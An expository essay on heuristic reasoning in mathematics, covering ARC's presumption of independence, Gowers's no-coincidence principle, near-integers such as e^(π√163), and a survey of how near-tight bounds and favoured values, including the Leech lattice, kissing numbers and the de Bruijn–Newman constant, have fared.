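A record of past cases shows how often candidate values turned out right, but not why. Mathematicians often make estimates without such a record, by calculating as far as they can from a quantity's definition and guessing where they get stuck. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out to turn this practice into a theory. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to use heuristic arguments of this kind to explain the behaviour of neural networks.

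### Treating quantities as independent

Their *heuristic arguments* combine ordinary deduction with one kind of guess. If a reasoner has estimated the averages of two quantities X and Y but doesn't know how they are related, she estimates the average of XY by multiplying those estimates. For two events, she multiplies their probabilities. This default is the *presumption of independence*, and she gives it up when someone points out a connection. Christiano, Neyman and Xu credit the idea to a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions older arguments of this sort, including one that Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam gave for Fermat's last theorem in 1971.

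The main example is the number of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, up to some large number N:

1. By the prime number theorem, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N.
2. The same goes for the number 2 above it.
3. Nobody can calculate the probability that both are prime, so the reasoner presumes independence and multiplies, which gives 1/ln²N.
4. There are N numbers to consider, so she expects about N/ln²N pairs.

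For N equal to one billion, this comes to about 2.3 million pairs. The presumption isn't quite right, because adding 2 to an odd prime gives another odd number, which has twice the usual chance of being prime. Possible divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes lowers that chance. Together these corrections multiply the estimate by about 1.32, to 3.1 million. If she also allows for primes being more common among smaller numbers, she gets 3,425,308. The true count is 3,424,506.

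Since N/ln²N grows without limit, a further use of the presumption gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1. Christiano and colleagues warn that this does not mean certainty. The calculated probability accounts for chance errors but not for the risk of an overlooked connection, which worries them more. An example of a chance error is that the simple estimate gives about one twin pair between 10,000 and 10,100, where there are four. An overlooked connection can make the prediction entirely wrong. The same four steps give a probability of 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, although the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

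Some connections are much harder to spot. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³ in positive whole numbers, the presumption predicts infinitely many solutions, about three of them with a and b up to a million. There are none in that range, which would happen by luck about 5% of the time, but here there is a reason. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so there can be no solutions without a small one. Taking this into account lowers the estimated probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

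But a prediction of rare solutions is sometimes right. Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions either, while the presumption predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988. In the smallest solution, d is 422,481.

### What an estimator should satisfy

A *heuristic estimator* is a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. Like a proof checker, it has to be given the arguments, but it returns an answer even when they fall short of proof. To get the probability of a statement, one uses it to estimate the quantity that is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

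As an example of a bad estimator, Christiano and colleagues describe one that uses only proved bounds and returns their midpoint. In 2004 it would have put the best density in 24 dimensions at about 1 + 8·10^-31 times the Leech lattice's, a value nobody had reason to believe. Their own, more general objection is that the estimates can be inconsistent with each other. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, and suppose that nobody can prove anything else about them. The midpoint estimate is then 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products equals 1 and the others equal 0, so they add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2.

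A good estimator should instead have these properties:

- *Constants*: the estimate of a fixed number is that number.
- *Linearity*: the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- *Respect for proofs*: given a proof that X is at least 0, some argument based on it keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- *Irrelevance*: an argument with no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X unchanged.
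- *Repetition and order*: repeating or rearranging the arguments makes no difference.
- *Presumption of independence*: the estimate of XY is the product of the separate estimates, unless some argument connects X and Y.

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six, and could state the properties of irrelevance and independence only informally.

An estimator with all six properties might still not determine what to believe about the Leech lattice in 2004. Let X again be the best packing density divided by the lattice's. Respect for proofs keeps the estimate of X between 1 and 1 + 1.65·10^-30, and linearity makes the probabilities of "X = 1" and "X is greater than 1" add up to 1. Coherence gave the same constraints, which leave the two individual probabilities undetermined.

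The presumption of independence doesn't obviously help, because the argument from a tiny gap has no step where one multiplies two unrelated probabilities. Christiano and colleagues do mention a similar argument, in which a mathematician may suspect that a theorem is false because it contains a constant like 3.14158, which looks as though it should be π. They count this as a different type of heuristic argument from the ones they want to formalise.

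They also separate *deductive* reasoning, which works forward from a definition, from *inductive* reasoning, which works back from observed results. For example, running a circuit on 1,000 random inputs may show that it nearly always outputs 1, but not why. Their programme concentrates on deductive reasoning. Experts reasoned inductively when they took the gap of 2004 as a sign of a magic function that nobody had found.

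In 2024 ARC's researchers added a requirement that an estimator's errors should be unpredictable. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with Y, the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Given no arguments, an estimator should count each digit as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so its estimate of Y is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the correct total.

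Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y from a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. *Iterated estimation* requires that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Before the estimator receives the proof about √101, for example, its forecast of its own next estimate should be 90. *Error orthogonality* extends this to other quantities. If Π₁ and Π₂ are both contained in Π, then for every X and Y,

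G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

If the estimate of X helped predict the error in the estimate of Y, one could improve the second estimate by adding a multiple of the first.

Christiano and colleagues find both properties appealing but see two problems. A program might satisfy them just by recognising questions about its own output and returning the required answer. They don't know whether this would still work if the estimator also had to be linear and respect proofs. The properties also give a designer little guidance, since even their simplest consequences involve the estimator's own code.

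They therefore tried a more concrete requirement, that errors should average out over a specified collection of problems and be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. This ran into trouble in both of their test cases:

- In a problem about products of correlated random quantities, they proved that finding the best linear combination of simple estimates is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. They conjecture that no fast method of any kind can combine such estimates exactly. They did find a fast approximate method, but it slows down badly when the estimates nearly duplicate one another.
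- The other case was the permanent of a matrix, a sum like the determinant but without the minus signs. Their combined estimate was sometimes negative for matrices with only positive entries, although the permanent of such a matrix is always positive.

They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed. It would in any case need a collection of problems, which the Leech lattice does not provide. Iterated estimation does apply to a single quantity, but it limits only how far confidence should be expected to move on average, not how far the 2004 bound should have moved it.

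### When a coincidence needs a reason

In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023), the mathematician Timothy Gowers offers a principle that bears more directly on near-tight bounds. His *no-coincidence principle* is that every "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics has a reason, though the reason need not be a proof. Gowers bases the principle on mathematical experience and uses it to interpret what people mean when they call an unproved statement probable.

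For example, most mathematicians believe that every digit appears equally often in π in the long run. If 7s eventually died out, Gowers argues, there would have to be a reason, and almost every reason he can imagine would have produced a visible bias within the first million digits. People have computed 62.8 trillion digits without finding one. On his account, "π almost certainly has no bias" means that explanations for a bias that doesn't show up in those digits are very rare. This makes the probability a frequency within a class of possible surprises, so it depends on how one defines the class. Gowers accepts that someone who learns more about a problem may define it differently.

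The principle covers only events that were very improbable beforehand and are also simple to describe. Six 9s in a row occur within the first 770 digits of π, and the chance of this was less than 1 in 1,000. Gowers finds it surprising, but not surprising enough to need an explanation. Jacob Hilton, one of ARC's researchers, suggests counting the possibilities that a short description can specify. Ten binary digits can specify 1,024, so if each has a 1% chance, about ten will happen for no reason. Only a number far above ten would need an explanation.

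Christiano and colleagues suggest a similar test for whether an argument explains a fact. It should make the fact much less surprising without itself being a long list of coincidences. Trying every input can prove that a circuit always outputs 1, but each step of that proof is as unexplained as the fact itself.

In 2025 Eric Neyman proposed a precise version of Gowers's principle in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits, networks of logic gates in which every output comes from exactly one input. Take a circuit with 3n binary digits going in and 3n coming out, and let P be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs of that form, and a random output ends in n zeros with probability 2^-n. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, the chance that it has property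 P is

(1 − 2^-n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, that is about 1 in 10^445. Yet some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every digit turns n final zeros into n final ones.

Neyman conjectures that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a short hint, and behaves as follows:

- For every circuit with property P, it accepts some hint.
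- For 99% of random circuits, it accepts no hint at all.

The hint corresponds to Gowers's reason. The conjecture is related to, but much weaker than, NP = coNP, a claim in complexity theory that would guarantee that every circuit with property P has a short proof of it. Neyman thinks that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics probably cannot settle it, because no proof could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

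An acceptable hint does not guarantee that the circuit has property P. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n digits of its input unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2^n inputs to the scrambled part end in n zeros, so the chance of property P rises to about 1/e, or 37%. Some of these circuits have the property, so the checker has to accept their structure as a reason. It will then also accept similar circuits that lack the property.

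There is little evidence for or against the conjecture. Neyman reported that in experiments, the small circuits with property P had very obvious structure. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) showed how a plausible extra assumption would lead to a stronger version of the conjecture.

*Competing with sampling* describes ARC's shift in 2025 towards a more practical goal, predicting a neural network's outputs better than random sampling of inputs does. According to a later comment under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC's researchers now picture a family of estimators, one for each computing budget, instead of a single G. A method that only has to beat random sampling can treat a difference of 10^-30 as zero, so this work is unlikely to explain when such a small gap is actually zero.

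### Thirty matching digits

In 24 dimensions, the lower bound comes from an explicit lattice, and the upper bound comes from a computer search for functions with the right Fourier transforms. The two constructions do not obviously force the bounds to be close, and in most dimensions they are not. If the ratio between them were spread evenly over a range of ordinary size, agreement to within 1.65 parts in 10^30 would be about as likely as 99 heads in a row. The agreement is also simple to state. By Gowers's principle, there should have been a reason for this agreement, and the magic function of 2016 provided one.

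The principle therefore gave mathematicians good grounds in 2004 to look for such a function. But they were also nearly sure that the Leech lattice is optimal, and that conclusion needs a further step. A reason for the agreement might make the best possible linear programming bound exactly equal to the lattice's density, in which case the lattice is optimal. Or it might make the two very close but unequal, and then the best density could be anywhere from the lattice's density up to the bound.

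Reasons often explain a pattern without making it hold everywhere. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leaving a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those leaving a remainder of 1. Mathematicians later found an explanation that relies on a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. But the primes leaving a remainder of 1 sometimes take the lead, first at 26,861, as John Leech discovered in 1957.

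Gowers distinguishes patterns that begin late from patterns that end late, which makes the further step look riskier. If π had a biased digit, a pattern would have to begin after trillions of digits with no sign of it, and he finds it very hard to imagine how anyone could prove that. An agreement that lasts for 30 digits and then fails is a pattern that ends late, and mathematicians know of natural examples.

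### A number that is almost whole

His main example is

e^(π√163) = 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…

It falls short of a whole number by about 7.5·10^-13. The chance that a random number is that close to a whole number, on either side, is about 1.5 in a trillion. As Gowers says, someone who had calculated only the first twelve decimal places, all of them 9s, could reasonably conclude that the number was whole.

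The explanation involves the j-function, a close relative of the modular forms that Viazovska used. For small nonzero values of q, it equals

j = 1/q + 744 + 196,884q + 21,493,760q² + …,

where every coefficient is a positive whole number. Now set q = −e^(−π√163). Number theorists can prove that j is then exactly −640,320³. It comes out whole because of a rare property of 163. If one adds √−163 to the rational numbers, the whole numbers of the enlarged system still factor into primes in only one way, and 163 is the largest number for which this works. Substituting gives

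−640,320³ = −e^(π√163) + 744 − 196,884·e^(−π√163) + …

and rearranging gives

e^(π√163) = 640,320³ + 744 − 196,884·e^(−π√163) + …

The first two terms add up to 262,537,412,640,768,744. Since e^(−π√163) is about 3.8·10^-18, the third term is about −7.5·10^-13, which is the observed shortfall. The next term is about 3·10^-28 and the later ones are smaller still, so they cannot cancel the third term. The formula therefore proves that the number is not an integer, as well as explaining why it is so close to one.

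The same calculation works for a few smaller numbers d that share the special property of 163:

| d | Whole number nearest to e^(π√d) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 885,480 | 0.22 |
| 43 | 884,736,744 | 2.2·10^-4 |
| 67 | 147,197,952,744 | 1.3·10^-6 |
| 163 | 262,537,412,640,768,744 | 7.5·10^-13 |

In each row, the shortfall is very nearly 196,884 divided by the number. Anyone who had seen the first three rows would expect the fourth number to miss as well. The linear programming bound has no similar series of misses that get smaller leading up to dimension 24.

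Knowing roughly where the explanation would come from would not have distinguished the cases, because modular forms explain both the exact agreement in 24 dimensions and the near miss of e^(π√163). The Leech lattice is even connected to the near miss. Dividing the series that counts the lattice's points at each distance by another modular form gives the j-function, apart from its constant term. As a result, the j-function's coefficient 196,884 is the lattice's kissing number, 196,560, plus 324.

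A stricter standard of closeness would not help either, even though the Leech lattice's bounds agreed far more closely than e^(π√163) agrees with a whole number. Gowers mentions that powers of the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2, are extremely close to whole numbers when divided by √5. The difference is about 2·10^-32 for the 150th power, and larger powers make it as small as one likes, but it is never zero.

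### What would separate the two cases

An estimator would first have to treat exact equality as a separate hypothesis, as the Bayesian calculation did by putting a point mass on X = 1. It would also need rules for handling arguments for or against that hypothesis.

Once the explanations are known, the answer in each case depends on the terms left over. For the Leech lattice, a magic function makes every dropped term of the Poisson formula zero. In the series for e^(π√163), the leftover terms have nonzero coefficients and do not cancel. An estimator that respected proofs could use these arguments to give the right answer in both cases.

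In 2004, however, nobody had a magic function, so the estimator would have needed probabilities for the different kinds of missing explanation. Christiano and colleagues consider estimators that allow for undiscovered reasons, but give no rule for weighing them. Suppose, for illustration, that exact and approximate reasons are equally common, and that 1 in 50 approximate reasons produces agreement to 30 digits. If we rule out chance, the odds of exact equality after the 2004 bound are 50 to 1. If 1 in 5 approximate reasons produces agreement to 12 digits, the odds of exact equality for a number like e^(π√163) are only 5 to 1.

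This would justify more confidence as the gap shrinks. But the invented figures play the same role as the prior in the Bayesian calculation, and no one has counted enough explanations to replace them with real figures.

Evidence other than the size of the gap could shift the odds further. An exact reason explained both the kissing bound of exactly 196,560 and, later, the simple fractions that Cohn and Miller found in their numerical data. An approximate reason would have explained neither. More computing can also help, but only by showing that a match is inexact. A few extra decimal places show that e^(π√163) falls just short of an integer, but no amount of extra computing could have proved that the gap in 24 dimensions closes completely.

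Using any of this evidence means reasoning backward, from observed results to an explanation nobody has seen. ARC's deductive estimators leave out this kind of reasoning. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic reasoning to work in both directions, but they began with deduction because they thought it would be simpler to formalise.

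## How near-tight bounds and favoured values have fared in mathematics

Nobody has counted how often an approximate reason imitates an exact one, but mathematicians have settled many problems in which they favoured a particular value beforehand. Those problems could supply a rough success rate, provided we keep apart three inferences that are easy to confuse:

- *Near-tight bounds*: proved lower and upper bounds almost meet, and people infer that the quantity equals the end that a known object attains. The inference about the Leech lattice in 2004 was of this kind.
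- *A favoured end*: the bounds are far apart, or one is missing, and people still expect the best value found so far to be the true one.
- *Matching digits*: a computed number agrees with a simple expression to many decimal places, and people infer that the two are equal, although no theorem makes that expression a bound.

A proved upper bound rules out every candidate above it, including those nobody has thought of. Confidence in the favoured end of the range left open depends much more on how hard people have looked for something better.

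### Bounds with almost nothing between them

In four dimensions, 24 balls can touch a central one. The linear programming bound for this kissing problem is about 25.56, so from 1979 the only possible answers were 24 and 25. Vitaly Arestov and Alexander Babenko proved in 1997 that the method could not exclude 25 with any choice of function, so more computing would not help. Oleg Musin proved in 2003 that the answer is 24 by letting the function be positive for balls on the far side of the central one and using geometry to limit how many balls could be there.

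The three-dimensional problem had a similar history. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Discover New Way for Spheres to ‘Kiss’*, Isaac Newton and the astronomer David Gregory are said to have disagreed in 1694 about whether 12 or 13 balls could touch a central one. Mathematicians proved in 1952 that Newton's answer, 12, was correct.

When the answer must be a whole number, though, the size of the gap is not very informative. The number of possible values matters, not the gap of about 4% between 24 and 25, and here the only alternative to 24 is 25.

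A closer parallel to the Leech lattice is the de Bruijn–Newman constant, written Λ. Planat and Raymond (2026), in *Certified Collision Exclusion and an Unconditional Upper Bound*, describe how it arises. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain function has only real zeros. Nicolaas de Bruijn placed this function in a family with one member for each value of a parameter t, and the original function is the member at t = 0. A member's zeros are all real exactly when t is at least Λ. The Riemann hypothesis is therefore true if and only if Λ is 0 or less.

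Charles Newman conjectured in 1976 that Λ is at least 0, and people looked for evidence in pairs of zeros very close together. As t decreases, two neighbouring zeros can collide and cease to be real. If they are δ apart at t = 0 and much further from all the others, they collide at about t = −δ²/8, so Λ cannot be much lower than that. Between 1994 and 2011, searches for closer pairs raised the lower bound from −4.4·10^-6 to −1.1·10^-11. In 2018 Brad Rodgers and Terence Tao proved that Λ is at least 0.

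Anyone who had inferred this from the computed bounds would have been right. As with the Leech lattice, mathematicians also had a reason to expect it that didn't depend on the size of the gap. They thought ever closer pairs would keep appearing among the larger zeros.

### Where the linear programming bound is not exact

The linear programming bound on packing density has a mixed record, but its failures are of a different kind. *A dual linear programming bound for sphere packing in dimension 36* (July 2026) lists 3, 4, 5, 6, 12 and 16 as the dimensions in which the bound is provably not exact. Proving this requires both a floor that the method cannot get below, whatever function one chooses, and a proof by some other method that every packing is less dense than that floor.

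In dimension 36, the paper shows only that the linear programming bound is at least 32.9 times the density of the best known packing. The method therefore cannot prove that packing optimal, but the bound could still be exact if a far denser packing exists. *Cusp Form Dimensions, Lattice Uniqueness, and LP Sharpness for Sphere Packing* (2026) credits Henry Cohn and Nicholas Triantafillou with results for dimensions 12, 16, 20, 28 and 32. For 20, 28 and 32, they likewise show only that the method cannot prove the best known packing optimal.

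Even when the bound is provably not exact, the favoured packing may be the best one. In three dimensions, the grocer's pyramid is optimal although the linear programming bound is too high. In four dimensions, the best known packing is a lattice called D4, which has 0.125 balls of radius 1 per unit of volume. *The Sphere Packing Problem in Dimension 4 and the Twenty-Four-Cell Conjecture* (2026) compares this with Cohn and Elkies' upper bound of 0.13126, which is about 5% higher, and explains that no choice of function in their method can close the gap. Anyone who expected the method to reach D4's density was wrong, but that is not evidence against D4 being the best packing.

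In no known case has the bound come within, say, one part in a million of the best known density and then turned out to be inexact. More recent work suggests that wide gaps often arise because the method gives too high a bound. *Improved lattice-packing bounds in small dimensions* (2026) adds a restriction on how many short vectors a lattice can have. For lattices, this gives upper bounds below the published linear programming values in every dimension from 17 to 40 except 24, where the bound was already exact.

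Cohn (2025), in *Sphere packing and the magic dimensions 8 and 24*, observes that when the best known packing densities and the upper bounds are plotted against dimension, the densities of E8 and the Leech lattice rise to meet the bound in dimensions 8 and 24, rather than the bound dipping to meet them. The method that gives the bound makes no reference to those two dimensions, so the exceptional behaviour came from the packings.

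### The bound in the plane

Mathematicians have known for over a century that the hexagonal lattice is the densest packing of circles in the plane. Cohn and Elkies conjectured in 2003 that the linear programming method could prove this, because their numerical bounds seemed to converge to the right density. Salmon still called their claim a conjecture in July 2026, in *Linear Programming Bounds for Fibered Sphere Packings*.

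In September 2026 OpenAI proved a related conjecture of Cohn and Kumar's. Suppose every two points repel each other with energy e^(−αr²), where r is the distance between them and α is positive. A pattern is *universally optimal* if, for every α, no other pattern with the same number of points per unit of area has less energy per point. The conjecture was that the hexagonal lattice is universally optimal, and OpenAI proved it by constructing magic functions for a version of the linear programming bound that applies to energy. Faulhuber and Petersen (2026), in *Uniqueness of the hexagonal lattice's universal optimality*, then proved that no other repeating pattern does equally well, even for a single value of α.

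OpenAI's result also settles the question about packing, if we combine it with a duality theorem that Salmon states:

1. Suppose that the best linear programming bound were above the hexagonal lattice's density. By duality, there would then be a "phantom packing" denser than the lattice. This is a weighted list of distances that meets all the conditions the method checks, whether or not any real packing has those distances.
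2. Stretch the phantom packing until it has as many points per unit of area as the lattice. Its smallest distance is now greater than the lattice's.
3. OpenAI's magic functions apply to phantom packings as well as real ones. The phantom's energy must therefore be at least the lattice's for every α.
4. When α is very large, nearly all the energy comes from the smallest distance. The phantom's smallest distance is greater, so its energy is lower than the lattice's, which contradicts step 3.

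The linear programming bound is therefore exact in dimension 2, and another of Salmon's theorems guarantees that a magic function exists. Dimension 1 is easy, and dimensions 8 and 24 were settled in 2016, so the bound is now proven exact in all four dimensions where numerical evidence had suggested it was.

### Favoured ends that turned out right

Newman's conjecture gave the lower bound on Λ. The Riemann hypothesis requires an upper bound of 0, but the proven bounds have stayed well above that. De Bruijn proved in 1950 that Λ is at most 1/2. In 2019 the Polymath collaboration lowered this to 0.22 in *Effective approximation of heat flow evolution of the Riemann ξ function*. David Platt and Tim Trudgian then reached 0.2 in *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3·10^12* (2020), after checking the hypothesis for all zeros up to height 3·10^12.

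According to Polymath's paper, progress was so slow because checking the hypothesis up to height T gives an upper bound roughly proportional to 1/log T. Reaching 0.1 would require checking it up to about 4.5·10^21, over a billion times as high as Platt and Trudgian went. If the bound kept falling at the same rate, reaching 0.01 would take a height of very roughly 10^200. The size of the gap therefore depended mainly on how much people had computed.

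Planat and Raymond list several smaller upper bounds from 2026, and their own, 0.156821, is dated 4 November. Sixteen days later, Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which makes Λ exactly 0. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, using several independent proof checkers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that the conclusion surprised nobody, because mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. They are very unlikely to have assumed this because Λ was known to lie between 0 and 0.2. One also can't express this gap as a fraction of the candidate value, because that value is 0.

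The moving sofa problem asks for the largest area of a flat shape that can be moved around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. Joseph Gerver found a shape with area 2.2195 in 1992, and Yoav Kallus and Dan Romik proved in 2018 that no such shape has an area above 2.37, which left a gap of 6.8%. In 2024 Jineon Baek proved that Gerver's shape is optimal.

For the fifth busy beaver number, people had no useful upper bound. This number is the most steps that a Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) with five states and two symbols can take before it halts, starting from a blank tape. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. By 2003 Georgi Georgiev's program had settled whether all but 43 machines halt, but if even one of those 43 had eventually halted, the answer could have been vastly larger. In 2024 an online collaboration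 called bbchallenge completed a computer-checked proof that 47,176,870 is correct.

People's confidence had grown because fewer machines remained unexplained, not because any interval had narrowed. For six states, the best known value has been far less stable. In 2022 Pavel Kropitz replaced a record with about 36,500 digits by one larger than a power tower of fifteen 10s.

### Favoured ends that failed

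In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that a suitable square grid is close to the best arrangement. The number of such pairs in that grid grows only slightly faster than n, so his conjecture amounts to a growth exponent of 1. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved in 1984 that the exponent is at most 4/3.

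OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. In The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, Will Sawin says the gain is about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles. This corresponds to an exponent of about 1.014, since 2^0.014 is about 1.01. The true exponent is therefore above the favoured value of 1, though the new construction moves only about 4% of the way from 1 to 4/3.

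The mathematician Thomas Bloom thinks that a human would have needed a lot of time to find this disproof, along with a willingness to bet against Erdős, the idea of moving Erdős's construction into more complicated number systems, and expertise in a specialised part of number theory. Few people can have met all four conditions, so the failure to find a better arrangement in 80 years was weaker evidence that Erdős was right than it seemed.

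Kissing numbers are another case where people may not have searched much. The record in dimension 17 had been 5,346 since the 1960s, and came from a slice of the Leech lattice. In a class project, an undergraduate named Anqi Li made room for more balls by changing the signs of some coordinates. She and her professor, Henry Cohn, raised the record to 5,730 in 2024 and also improved the records in dimensions 18 to 21. Cohn told Quanta Magazine that he would have tried harder to talk one of his graduate students out of the project, because working on something hopeless can harm a career.

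However, these records were not really favoured values, because mathematicians already suspected that slices of the Leech lattice were not optimal. The best upper bound in dimension 17 is 10,978, about twice the old record. In dimension 11, where the upper bound is 868, the record rose from 582 to 592 in 2022 and to 593 in 2025. Cohn comments that the long stagnation did not mean people were approaching the truth.

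The lower bound on the chromatic number of the plane has also moved after long pauses. This number is the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. Seven are enough. The lower bound was 4 from 1950 until Aubrey de Grey raised it to 5 in 2018, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a proof that five colours are not enough, which raises it to 6.

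### How large is the excess when a favourite loses?

The Bayesian calculation for the Leech lattice depended heavily on how small an excess one considered plausible. Past improvements on the best known objects give some evidence about how small an excess can be. The new kissing arrangement in dimension 17 has 7% more balls than the old one, and the first improvement in dimension 11 was 1.7%. Gerver's sofa is 0.55% larger than the previous best, John Hammersley's, which has area π/2 + 2/π, or about 2.2074. In 1887 Lord Kelvin proposed a way of dividing space into cells of equal volume with the least surface area, and in 1993 Denis Weaire and Robert Phelan found one with 0.3% less.

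In 1992 H. C. Hansen made a much smaller improvement on a problem of Henri Lebesgue's, which asks for the smallest convex shape that can cover every flat figure of diameter 1. Hansen trimmed the best known shape twice, and his second cut reduced its area of 0.844 by only 8·10^-21, or about one part in 10^20.

The excess in the Bayesian calculation is the amount by which the best possible object beats the candidate, and one improvement gives only a minimum for that. Hansen's last cut therefore gives little support to the sceptic who thinks that a packing could beat the Leech lattice by less than 10^-30. In 2015 John Baez, Karine Bagdasaryan and Philip Gibbs removed a further 2.2·10^-5 from Lebesgue's shape, so the room for improvement was at least 10^15 times as large as Hansen's last cut. In each of these cases, the full excess is at least a few parts in 100,000. This favours the even prior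 over the slowly falling one, but only weakly, because people are more likely to discover large improvements than small ones.

### Digits that match for a while

Matching digits have the worst record, partly because mathematicians have deliberately constructed misleading examples. In 1992 Jonathan and Peter Borwein published one that uses tanh π, which is about 0.99627. The sum of ⌊n tanh π⌋/10^n over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number, agrees with 1/81 to 268 decimal places but is not equal to it.

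Because tanh π is just below 1, n·tanh π is slightly less than n, and it rounds down to n − 1 for every n up to 268. If this went on forever, the total would be

0/10 + 1/100 + 2/1,000 + 3/10,000 + … = 1/81.

But the shortfall grows by about 0.0037 with each step in n, and it first exceeds 1 at n = 269. From there on, the rounded number is smaller than n − 1, which leaves the total about 1.1·10^-269 below 1/81. Replacing π with 2π extends the agreement to about 143,000 decimal places, so the number of matching digits depends entirely on the designer's choice.

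Jonathan Borwein and his colleagues also publicised the integral

∫ cos(2x) · cos(x) · cos(x/2) · cos(x/3) · cos(x/4) … dx, for x from 0 to infinity.

It is within 10^-42 of π/8, but slightly smaller. Byron Schmuland's work on random sums explains why. Toss a coin to choose each sign in the sum ±1 ± 1/2 ± 1/3 ± 1/4 and so on. The integral equals π times the probability density of this sum at the value 2, and one can work out the density as follows:

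1. The terms ±1, ±1/2, ±1/4, ±1/8 and so on add up to a number that is spread evenly between −2 and 2, with density 1/4.
2. Let V be the sum of all the other terms. The whole sum can equal 2 only if V is between 0 and 4, so its density at 2 is 1/4 times the probability of this.
3. V is as likely to be positive as negative. If it could never exceed 4, that probability would be exactly 1/2, the density 1/8 and the integral π/8.
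4. V can exceed 4 if enough of its signs are positive, but the probability is only about 9·10^-43. The integral is therefore too small by π/4 times that probability, or about 7·10^-43.

This is an approximate reason of the kind that weakens Gowers's principle as an argument for exact equality.

Matching digits have also led to correct conclusions. Cohn and Miller recognised four coefficients as fractions, such as 14347/5460, and all four turned out to be right. Cohn's 2025 lecture shows 28 decimal places for each coefficient. Writing 14347/5460 takes nine digits, so it matched many more digits than one would expect by luck. But 1/81 is even simpler and matched 268 digits of a number it does not equal, so one cannot tell from the number of surplus digits whether a match is exact.

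A careful programmer could calculate the cosine integral with a proved error margin of 10^-40, giving two very close bounds with π/8 between them. This would still differ from the case of the Leech lattice in 2004. The best packing density had to be at least that of the Leech lattice, because that packing exists, whereas no known theorem prevented the integral from being slightly less than π/8.

### The cases side by side

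| Problem | Known beforehand | Favoured value or record | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Near-tight bounds** | | | |
| Kissing number, dimension 4 | 24 or 25 | 24 | right, 2003 |
| Packing, dimension 8 | gap of 10^-14 | E8 | right, 2016 |
| Packing, dimension 24 | gap of 1.65·10^-30 | Leech lattice | right, 2016 |
| Newman's conjecture | Λ ≥ −1.1·10^-11 | Λ ≥ 0 | right, 2018 |
| **Favoured end** | | | |
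| De Bruijn–Newman constant | 0 to 0.2 | 0 | right, 2026 |
| Moving sofa | 2.2195 to 2.37 | 2.2195 | right, 2024 |
| Fifth busy beaver number | at least 47,176,870 | 47,176,870 | right, 2024 |
| Unit distance exponent | 1 to 4/3 | 1 | wrong, 2026 |
| Kissing number, dimension 11 | 582 to 868 | 582 (record only) | beaten, 2022 |
| Kissing number, dimension 17 | 5,346 to 10,978 | 5,346 (record only) | beaten, 2024 |
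| **Matching digits** | | | |
| Four magic function coefficients | 28 decimals shown | simple fractions | right |
| Borweins' series | 268 decimals | 1/81 | wrong |
| Cosine integral | within 10^-42 | π/8 | wrong |

Newman's conjecture fits the first group only loosely, because it concerned one side of Λ and the upper bound was still far away.

### Which cases get into the record

Success rates taken directly from this table would be misleading because of how its cases were chosen. The table includes the two false matches because their designers meant to fool people, and the four true ones because they belong to a famous proof. A fair sample would consist of numbers that people happened to calculate and then recognised, but nobody has kept such a list.

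The record of near-tight bounds has a less obvious bias. Suppose the best packing in 24 dimensions had been denser than the Leech lattice by one part in 10^31. To discover this, someone would have had to find a rearrangement that gains about one ball in every 10^31 and prove that it works. Very likely nobody would have, and the problem would still be open. Successes enter the record when someone finds a proof, while failures may never be detected. We should therefore expect a perfect record even if the inference sometimes fails.

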